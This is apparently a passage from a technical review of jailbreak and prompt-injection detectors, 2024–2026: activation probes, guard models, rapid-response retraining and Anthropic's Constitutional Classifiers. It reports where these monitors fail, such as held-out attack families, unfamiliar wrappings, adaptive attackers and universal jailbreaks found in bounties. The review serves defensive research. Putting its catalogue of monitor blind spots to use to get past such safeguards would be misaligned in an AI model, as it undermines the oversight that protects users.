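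Tava's finding is compatible with Liu's because the two made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues found that attacks stay more varied when the defender keeps changing than when it is fixed, while Tava found that his attacker's attacks became less varied than they were before training. He had no fixed defender for comparison, so his experiment can't show whether the attacks narrowed because the two models trained together or would have narrowed from rewarding success alone. He also didn't measure how well the defenders resisted other attack families. Bullwinkel's explanation for the poor result on DAN is plausible, but testing it directly would require training some defenders on narrow attacks and others on varied ones, then comparing them on families that neither group had seen.

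## Detectors that read the model's internal activations, 2024 to 2026

Like latent adversarial training, probes work best if a harmful request produces similar activations however an attacker disguises it. They also require very little extra computation, because the language model computes its activations anyway, whereas a guard model has to process the whole prompt again.

A simple probe tested on twelve jailbreak families absent from its training data usually scored attacks higher than harmless prompts. But at a false positive rate of about 1%, it caught only 19% to 42% of the attacks, depending on the language model.

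### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and in Llama 3.1 8B each list has 4,096 numbers. Many probes use only the last token's list at a single layer, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt. If h is that list, a linear probe calculates

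probability that the prompt is harmful = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. Training fits w and b to labelled examples without changing the language model.

Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is −1. A plain harmful request with activations (2, 1) gets a total of 2, which is a probability of 88%. A harmless request with activations (0.5, 1) gets −1, or 27%. If a new wrapping moves the harmful request's activations to (2.5, 2), the total is still 2 and the probability is still 88%. If the wrapping moves them to (2, 4) instead, the total falls to −1 and the attack gets the same 27% as the harmless request. A new wrapping can therefore change the activations a great deal with little effect on the probe's output, as long as the weighted sum stays about the same.

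Detectors that read activations do well on data similar to their training data but worse on new data. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a separate probe at each layer on 3,600 examples and tested it on 400 others from the same collection. Accuracy was as low as 76% in the early layers and reached 93% in later ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), an activation-based detector had an AUC of about 0.98 on the collection it was trained on and about 0.80 on a new one, WildJailbreak.

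### Attack methods left out of training

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and gave the resulting prompts to five language models. An automated judge labelled each attempt by whether it had obtained a harmful answer, and the researchers trained probes to predict that label from the model's activations on the prompt. When all the methods appeared in both training and testing, and half of the attempts had succeeded, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

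The researchers then left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the missing method was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. More complex probes had the same problem. The probes did consistently better only on a Mistral model without safety training.

These probes, however, predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, not whether a prompt had harmful intent. Every prompt contained a harmful request, so a detector of harmful intent should have flagged them all. A probe that predicts success can do well on familiar methods by recognising the method and learning how often it works, but it can't learn this for a method missing from its training data. Kirch and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that different jailbreaks succeed for different internal reasons, but only indirect evidence about how well a probe would detect a new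 jailbreak.

Tehabsim and colleagues provide a more direct test. They trained a linear probe on 800 harmless prompts and 800 harmful ones, then tested it on twelve jailbreak families that were not in the training data. They set the thresholds on prompts from real users:

| Language model | Average AUC | Detection rate, 5% false positive target | Detection rate, 1% false positive target |
|---|---|---|---|
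| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The AUCs suggest that the activations often still carry some sign of a harmful request when the attack is unfamiliar. But the averages hide large differences between attack families. At the 5% target, the probe caught 47% of SAA attacks on Mistral and almost none on the other three models.

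*BASIS* (2026) reports a much more favourable result for probes tested on six types of prompt injection against the language model Qwen3-8B. A probe trained on any one type ranked the other five perfectly. Training on a mixture of all six made the probabilities more accurate but could not improve the ranking. However, the types are closely related, and one combines others, so this may be closer to a test on variants than on new families.

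### Wording that probes mistake for harm

Probes can fail on new data even when nobody has disguised the request. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes for seven language models. They combined harmless instructions from a dataset called Alpaca with harmful requests from one of two other datasets, using at most 500 prompts from each. They then tested the probes on three datasets that were not in the training data:

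| Test data | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back prompts from the training datasets | 98.8% | 100% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2% | 95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 0% | 30.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 0.4% | 43.4% |

Wang and colleagues describe the drops as 15 to 99 points, but some on Dolly were as small as 4 points. Every drop on the two harmful datasets was at least 56 points. The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, including plain requests for harmful help, rather than guessing at random.

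A lower threshold might have caught some of these misses, but the probes already flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless Dolly prompts. Accuracy at one threshold can't show how much of the loss came from poor ranking and how much from a badly placed threshold.

The researchers suspected that the probes had learned how harmful requests are usually phrased. They first showed that phrasing alone was enough to separate the training datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and usually above 95%. This doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues, so they tested the probes on altered prompts:

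1. GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. Probes for three models wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these questions.
2. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless questions from two of the datasets so that they no longer followed the original phrasing. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.

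Since the questions were harmless both times, the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. The probes also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained words common in harmful ones, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer program.

Wang and colleagues found similar losses whichever layer or type of classifier they used, and concluded that the weakness is inherent to probing. It is equally plausible that the training data gave the probes little reason to learn anything beyond phrasing, which is a reliable cue if harmless examples are rarely phrased like harmful ones. Three of the language models were 96.5% to 100% accurate when the researchers asked them whether each prompt was harmful, so the models could make the distinction even though the probes had not learned to use it.

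*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares each conversation containing an injection with a "clean twin", the same conversation without the injection. Across six models, the median AUC of ordinary probes was 0.99 in a standard test but 0.87 against the twins. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data raised the AUC against the twins to 0.98, at least in applications the probes had trained on. Pairs of examples with opposite labels may have helped Vidgen and colleagues' hate speech detectors for the same reason.

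A probe can learn more than keywords and still raise too many false alarms. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it. On an independent set of prompts, the probes lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper also found that a probe trained on one version of a model kept a similar AUC on two later versions, so a developer may not need a new probe after every update.

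### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only two datasets, which made a narrow shortcut especially likely. Fomin tested whether a much larger mixture would solve the problem, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. For each language model, he trained a linear probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. He treated two very similar datasets as one.

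| Language model | AUC, random split | AUC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four probes performed almost equally well under a random split, so no one could have predicted from those results that two of them would do much worse on new datasets.

The gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks and harmless prompts, so datasets with only one kind of prompt don't explain the whole gap. On one of the five, which is split almost equally between the two kinds, the probe for Llama was 94.5% accurate when its training data included other prompts from the same source and 69.1% accurate when it didn't.

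Results also varied widely between datasets. When tested on a dataset left out of its training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, 90.8% in AdvBench and 42.8% in HarmBench. The probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of the attacks in InjecAgent. A probe with a good average over held-out datasets may therefore still perform poorly on a new one.

In a stricter test, Fomin left whole categories out of the training data. Leaving out both AdvBench and HarmBench lowered average accuracy on the two from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out two jailbreak datasets together lowered accuracy only from 70.8% to 69.8%. Other datasets still in the mixture appear to have contained jailbreaks, so the small drop may not mean that a probe can recognise jailbreaks without training on any.

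### Shortcuts and attempts to remove them

To find out what the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. He trained a classifier on these features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on a single dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j after training on all the data, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is missing, the feature's retention is

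r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i

Suppose a feature has a weight of 4.0, and datasets are removed one at a time. If most removals leave the weight between 3.6 and 4.2 but one cuts it to 0.4, the feature's retention is 0.1, which means its weight depended almost entirely on that one dataset. A negative retention means that removing a dataset changed the feature from a sign of attack to a sign of harmlessness, or the reverse.

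Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 for Gemma. The Llama count ranges from 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 to 28 with a cut-off of 0.7. A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a genuine sign of that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is removed.

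Removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took over their role. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these particular features caused the gap. He also tried seven general remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change on held-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Removing the directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
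| Giving small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Removing shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Domain-adversarial training, which uses no new attacks, adds a second classifier trained to predict which dataset each example came from. Training also adjusts the detector's internal features to make those predictions fail. Accuracy rose by 13 points on one dataset but fell by 9 on another, and Fomin found no settings that gave a stable improvement.

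For the second remedy, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. The score rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email injections but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The problem may be hard to fix because some of the information that identifies a dataset also seems to identify attacks, so a developer can't simply delete it.

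### Probes compared with text guard models

Some of the same attacks are hard for guard models too. Fomin compared the Llama probe with Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, setting the probe's threshold each time to match the other detector's false positive rate. The probe had not trained on the dataset being tested. The table gives detection rates:

| Type of attack | Llama Guard, 3.0% false positives | Probe, 3.0% false positives | Prompt Guard 2, 0.4% false positives | Probe, 0.4% false positives |
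|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Injections in outside material | 27.4% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 15.2% | 54.1% | 100% | 11.5% |

The probe caught almost twice as many jailbreaks as Llama Guard but far fewer plain harmful requests. This is consistent with the probe having been trained on other jailbreak datasets and Llama Guard having been designed mainly to recognise harmful content. Since they miss different attacks, running both could catch more, with a combined false positive rate of between 3% and 6%, but Fomin did not test the combination.

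Compared with Prompt Guard 2, however, the probe caught less than half as many jailbreaks at a 0.4% false positive rate, though it caught more plain harmful requests. Whether probes detect jailbreaks better therefore depends on the guard model they are compared with and on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

### Telling the model to classify the prompt

A developer can also change the activations that a probe receives. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's prompt, telling the language model to start its response by classifying the input. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction and answers the original prompt as usual, so the model never writes the classification. Because the model has already processed the prompt, the method only requires it to process 29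 more tokens.

They tested the idea on nine datasets containing attacks, leaving each out of training in turn. They also tried a version with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign". These are averages over the nine datasets, with detection rates at a 1% false positive rate:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, no instruction | 0.897 | 0.917 | 0.942 |
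| AUC, labels A and B | 0.934 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| AUC, malicious and benign | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.947 |
| Detection rate, no instruction | 31% | 18% | 30% |
| Detection rate, labels A and B | 22% | 35% | 34% |
| Detection rate, malicious and benign | 51% | 42% | 35% |

The instruction raised AUC by almost 4 points on Llama and by about 3 on Gemma, but hardly at all on Qwen, where the probe was already better at ranking attacks. Meaningless labels improved the ranking about as much as real ones. The request to classify seems to matter more for ranking than what the classes mean, although it isn't clear why.

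Real labels had a clear advantage at the strict threshold. On Llama, they raised the detection rate by 20 points, while meaningless labels lowered it by 8. Some of Gemma's improvement came from having any instruction at all, since an instruction only to read the message carefully raised its detection rate by 17 points. Even with the best instruction, the probes missed about half or more of the attacks.

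David and Fomin also tried probe designs that combine information from the whole prompt instead of using a single token, and the instruction improved AUC in 110 of 120 comparisons. The best instruction varied with the design. The datasets and instructions were short and chat-like, so the result may not carry over to long documents or the records of software agents.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind needed probes that would work on much longer inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because many legitimate questions from programmers and security staff look similar.

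Their simplest probe averages the scores of all the tokens:

score = (1/n) × the sum of w·x_j over all tokens j

where n is the number of tokens and x_j is the list of activations for token j. Suppose a harmful request is 100 tokens long and scores 4 per token. On its own, it has an average of 4. If it comes with 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each, the average drops to almost exactly −1, and the probe sees nothing suspicious.

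Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts, because each extra token is another chance for one. One probe of this type flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The weights depend on the activations, so some tokens can count more than others.

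They compared 16 classifiers, including three Gemini models with written instructions. These are the results for five of them:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Multi-message attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | AI-written jailbreaks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
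| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The probes were not trained on either jailbreak set, so those columns measure how well they detect a familiar kind of payload in new wrappings. On published jailbreaks, a better probe design cut the miss rate from 70.5% to 2.4% without new training data, one of the best results for probes on unfamiliar wrappings. But the selected probe missed 42.5% of the jailbreaks that another Gemini model wrote, so success on one set of new wrappings did not carry over to the other.

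Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. Their results show the value of design more clearly, because most of the probes were trained on the same data. The main evidence about data is that adding long prompts to the training set cut the share of long attacks that the weighted-average probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%. The selected probe did nearly as well without long prompts, and training on them took 22 times as much computation. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several messages, even though its training data included such attacks.

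Probes can also work with a larger detector. The researchers accepted the probe's classification when its score was clear and sent uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the margins of error are wide. This arrangement can't correct a probe that confidently classifies a new attack as harmless.

Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, and Anthropic uses them in Constitutional Classifiers++, the newer version of its detectors. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attacker.

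### Thresholds and reference data

The threshold can fail even without an adaptive attacker. MTK's false positive rate was meant to be 5% but was between 11.6% and 27.2% on real users' prompts. The simpler linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had the same problem, with rates of 12.4% to 19.8%. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded the 5% target.

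Probes are prone to this because their scores can depend on things other than harm. One of the probes in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* separated harmful from harmless prompts in one benchmark with an AUC of 0.933, but it also separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.792. A threshold set on one harmless collection will produce too many false alarms on another that generally scores higher.

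Setting the threshold on real prompts brings the false positive rate back near its target but lowers measured detection. For the linear probe, average detection over the twelve attack families fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The higher figures came from thresholds that also flagged far more harmless prompts than intended.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four internal detectors on four language models. At the 1% target, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model. The linear probe did best, ahead of more elaborate methods such as MTK.

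A developer might try to fix the worst gaps by adding examples of the attacks that a detector misses. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with MTK, which compares each new prompt with 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts. They replaced 200 of the harmful references with prompts in the style of SAA, making sure that none of them appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They then reset the threshold for 5% false positives:

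| Language model | SAA detected, ordinary replacements | SAA detected, SAA-style replacements | Other families detected, ordinary replacements | Other families detected, SAA-style replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The new references greatly improved detection of SAA on three models. Detection of the other eleven families fell modestly on two of those models and did not fall on the third, Llama-2. On Mistral, the new references did not improve detection of SAA, and average detection of the other families fell by more than three-quarters.

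MTK's method probably explains some of this. It detects prompts whose position among the references is unusual for a harmless prompt, rather than harm itself, so changing the references changes what counts as unusual for every attack family at once. Guard models don't necessarily have this weakness. Sangfor's later updates, for example, mostly preserved the gains from earlier ones. Still, a developer who tests an update only on the attack it was meant to catch could miss a large loss on other attacks.

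### Recognising a new method from a stream of attacks

Activations can also help an operator notice that a new attack method has appeared. Qian and colleagues do this by comparing a stream of attacks with every known method. Their main monitor works as follows:

1. It reduces each prompt's activations to at most 32 numbers and measures the prompt's distance from the centre of each known method, allowing for how much that method's prompts normally vary.
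2. For each known method, it compares this distance with those of stored examples. If n is the number of stored examples and m is the number at least as far from the centre as the new prompt, it calculates p = (1 + m) / (n + 1). A small p means that the prompt would be unusual for that method.
3. It converts p into evidence against the method, −ln p, and averages this over the ten most recent prompts.
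4. It takes the lowest average among the known methods. If this stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, it raises an alarm.

Suppose there are 99 stored examples of a method. If 49 of them are at least as far from the centre as a new prompt, p is 0.5 and the evidence against the method is 0.7. If none are, p is 0.01 and the evidence is 4.6. Because step 4 takes the lowest average, the monitor raises an alarm only when no known method fits. A stream that switches from one known method to another soon fits the second method well, so the lowest average falls again. In tests, such switches caused alarms in only 0.6% of streams.

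Qian and colleagues also proved a limit on how quickly the monitor can be sure of detecting a new method. The number of recent prompts their guarantee requires is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the threshold and the average evidence against the closest known method. Halving the gap therefore quadruples this number. Across the eleven attack methods they tested, a small sample, the correlation between the gap and the detection rate was 0.98.

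The monitor's short memory is a disadvantage when a new method differs only slightly from a known one. The cumulative monitor described earlier detected 65% of new methods, and a less cautious version detected 72%, with 8 false alarms in 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method. But each stream in the main test contained 1,000 attacks, and every attack after the switch used the new method. An operator who sees a new jailbreak only a few times, mixed in with older ones, would have much less evidence.

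## Training on many and varied attacks, 2024 to 2026

A developer who has seen only a few examples of a new jailbreak can generate more like them. Developers can also prepare in advance, by training on so many kinds of attack that a new one is likely to resemble something in the training data. Researchers describe both as making the data more diverse, but the word covers three different things:

- more examples of one attack family, with different wordings and payloads
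- more attack families
- more harmful topics, and more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Suppose a developer can train a detector on 10,000 prompts. Using 10,000 versions of one role-play jailbreak should help it catch variants of that jailbreak, but using 500 versions each of 20 techniques should be more useful against a new family. Replacing half the prompts with harmless role-play prompts should reduce false alarms, which would let the developer lower the detection threshold and catch more attacks. Most studies change more than one of these things at once, so they often show that better data helped but not which change was responsible.

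### One real attack and a thousand imitations

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that no detector will stop every jailbreak and asked how quickly a developer could block a new one after seeing it. They used six published attack strategies: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. They also prepared a variant of each only for testing. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, with 100 for training and a different 100 for each test.

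Their method has three steps:

1. The developer collects a few successful attacks, or in the hardest case a single one for each strategy.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, imitates each attack with other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. The developer updates a defence with the real attacks, the imitations and harmless chatbot prompts.

They compared five defences:

| Defence | What the update does | Performance on unseen variants |
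|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains the guard model Llama Guard 2 on the new data | Best of the five |
| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns that match the attacks | Much worse than on the original strategies |
| Embedding | Trains a small classifier on a numerical summary of each prompt | Much worse than on the original strategies |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the guard model the five most similar known attacks | Somewhat worse than on the original strategies |
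| Defence prompt | Adds a protective instruction to the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on the original strategies |

Given one real example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard model cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on variants of them. An attack that had worked half the time would then work 0.2% of the time if it used the same strategy, or 3.2% if it used a variant. The text patterns were also very effective against the original strategies, but a pattern that matches particular words is easy to evade by rewording the attack.

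The fine-tuned guard model raised few extra false alarms on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Its new training data included harmless WildChat prompts, which made the test somewhat easy. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity probably explains some of the good result.

All six strategies contributed to the training data, so the 93.6% measures how well the guard model recognises variants of known families. It does not measure how well the model would detect a seventh strategy. Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector was also nearly perfect on familiar attacks, but it missed about nine in ten attacks from two new families.

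Peng and colleagues also varied the number of imitations. With none, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the fine-tuned guard model, averaged over the original strategies and the variants. With 1,000 attempts to imitate each strategy, that fell to about 1.3%. When they had fewer imitations, they repeated examples to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from more varied examples rather than more training. Attack success roughly halved for the text patterns and the embedding classifier, and hardly changed for the defence prompt.

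Using a stronger model to write the imitations helped less. Attack success against the fine-tuned guard model fell by about 40% between the weakest and strongest writing models, which ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, but the decline wasn't steady. Both results concern variety within known families. Adding imitations also has limits, since a language model may keep producing similar attacks, as Tava found with his trained attackers.

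Rapid response depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise harmful answers after the chatbot has sent them, even if checking them before sending would be too slow or expensive. This later check gives the method an advantage over self-training, in which a detector that misses a new attack labels it harmless. But somebody may already have received a harmful answer by then, so the researchers recommend rapid response mainly for harms that take many exchanges to cause, and warn against relying on it alone where one answer could do serious damage.

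### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from the content that a chatbot should not provide, so developers can generate training data before anyone has attacked the system. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

1. The developers write rules in plain English that list harmful and harmless categories of content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry.
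2. A language model without refusal training writes prompts for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software makes altered copies by translating, paraphrasing and applying known jailbreak techniques, separately and in combination.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless prompts and answers, and fine-tune two language models as detectors. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

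The output classifier has to predict from an unfinished answer whether the whole answer will be harmful. At each token it produces a probability p, and the system stops the answer if p exceeds a threshold. Since the system can't undo a stop, the highest value so far is what matters in use. Training on that value from the beginning is unstable, because only the token with the highest p affects the update. The developers therefore introduce it gradually:

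score at the current token = (1 − ω) × current p + ω × highest p so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Suppose the first four tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3. The score at the fourth token is 0.3 when ω is 0, 0.5 when ω is 0.5, and 0.7 when ω is 1.

Sharma and colleagues found that in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, users would have seen harmful information before the answer was stopped partway.

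### Tests by people and by machines

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (margin of error 3,242 to 7,417). To succeed, a single strategy had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unprotected model would give, the best participant got six answers across all of their reports.

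The prototype was too strict to deploy because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The result shows that a very strict detector can resist skilled attackers for thousands of hours, but not that a usable one can.

Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to explain why they care most about universal jailbreaks. In the model, a dangerous project has 50 steps, and someone has a 95% chance of completing each step after a full answer and a 50% chance after a partial one. An unprotected chatbot gives full answers every time, so the chance of completing the project is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the detectors let through full answers for 60% of the steps and partial answers for the rest, the chance of completing each step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 falls to about 2 in a million.

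Under these assumptions, even a detector that misses a lot can prevent most of the harm. However, the model overstates the benefit because it assumes that every step is independent and that people can't notice a mistake and ask again. It also doesn't apply to harms that need only one answer.

To make a more practical version, Anthropic wrote many more rules describing harmless content, used a smaller language model for the classifiers and adjusted the thresholds. The researchers tested this version on automated jailbreaks built around ten questions about chemical weapons. The main test used 5,681 attempts with techniques and alterations that were not in the training data, some of them entirely new. In this test, attack success fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

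This is strong evidence that a detector can catch new wrappings, but the researchers chose the thresholds using their own collection of jailbreaks, which may have made the result look better than it should. False positives were also much more common on prompts close to the forbidden topic. The classifiers blocked another 3.4% of users' chemistry-related prompts and wrongly flagged 26% of the questions in a set of very difficult chemistry problems.

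The attacks in the automated test also couldn't adapt to the classifiers. In the public challenge of February 2025, participants could keep trying, and someone got through all eight levels within days.

### Which kinds of variety helped

Sharma and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on different data and found that altering the prompts and answers in more ways generally raised the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. In this experiment they held the training data at a quarter of the usual amount, so the gain can't come from extra examples. This is some of the most direct evidence that a wider range of alterations helps a detector. But the alterations include translations and paraphrases as well as jailbreak techniques, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding attack families.

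Adding data generated from the harmless rules also improved detection by more than 40%, even though the classifiers already had a large pool of ordinary harmless examples. Harmless examples close to the boundary help a detector learn where the boundary is. The rules cover harmless chemistry, harmless subjects unrelated to chemistry, and harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, which this detector isn't meant to catch. Leaving out any of these groups made the classifiers worse.

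When Anthropic generated extra attacks automatically, some of the accompanying "harmless" prompts resembled the forbidden categories so closely that their labels became unreliable. Anthropic left this data out of the practical version, although similar data had helped the prototype.

### Recognising the content or the technique

The output classifier did better on the held-out jailbreaks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a new jailbreak technique changes the prompt, but a successful answer still contains much the same forbidden information, so the attack is not really new to the output classifier. Second, some of the new techniques made the chatbot's answers worse, and these odd answers may have been easier to flag.

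Every attack in the automated test asked about a topic that the rules already covered, so a good part of the success against new techniques probably came from recognising familiar content. The result is still useful to an operator who worries mainly about a few dangerous topics and can list them in advance. But it can't be applied to a general jailbreak detector, which has to recognise harmful requests of every kind.

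The classifiers will also miss a harmful topic that nobody wrote a rule for. The chemical weapons version, for instance, would not flag a request for help robbing a bank. Three of the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe in detail at Sangfor were new kinds of content in undisguised prompts. Anthropic's remedy is to write another rule and generate new data from it, which should be faster than waiting to collect real examples.

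Classifiers can also miss jailbreaks that ask for familiar content. Google's selected Gemini probe missed 42.5% of one set of jailbreaks, even though it had trained on requests for the same kind of help. Anthropic trained the input classifier in its Constitutional Classifiers to block certain suspicious techniques whatever the topic, so that system doesn't rely on content alone.

### The 2026 version

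Further testing found attacks that got past the pair of separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes. First, the researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to the larger one. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute.

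In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. People were paid to attack each version. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that obtained at least half of the available detail on more than five of eight questions:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Cost, relative to the first system | Ordinary traffic refused |
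|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The later system clearly uses less compute. Its improvement in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities, and if attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests, and the systems protected different chatbots.

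Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their own version of the older design already had a rate of 0.073%, so most of the reduction came before the new design.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that got answers to all eight questions with half the available detail. They had found four such attacks on the separate classifiers and one on the exchange classifier. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two language models, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so a bounty that ends without one is weak evidence that none exists.

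The 2026 work also suggests that combining different kinds of detector helps. On about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data, a probe and a fine-tuned language model together let fewer attacks through than either alone. Combining two language models helped much less. The scores of the probe and the language model were less correlated than those of the two language models, so each could make up for more of the other's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues used the test data to choose the best weights for combining the scores, which exaggerates the gain a little, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

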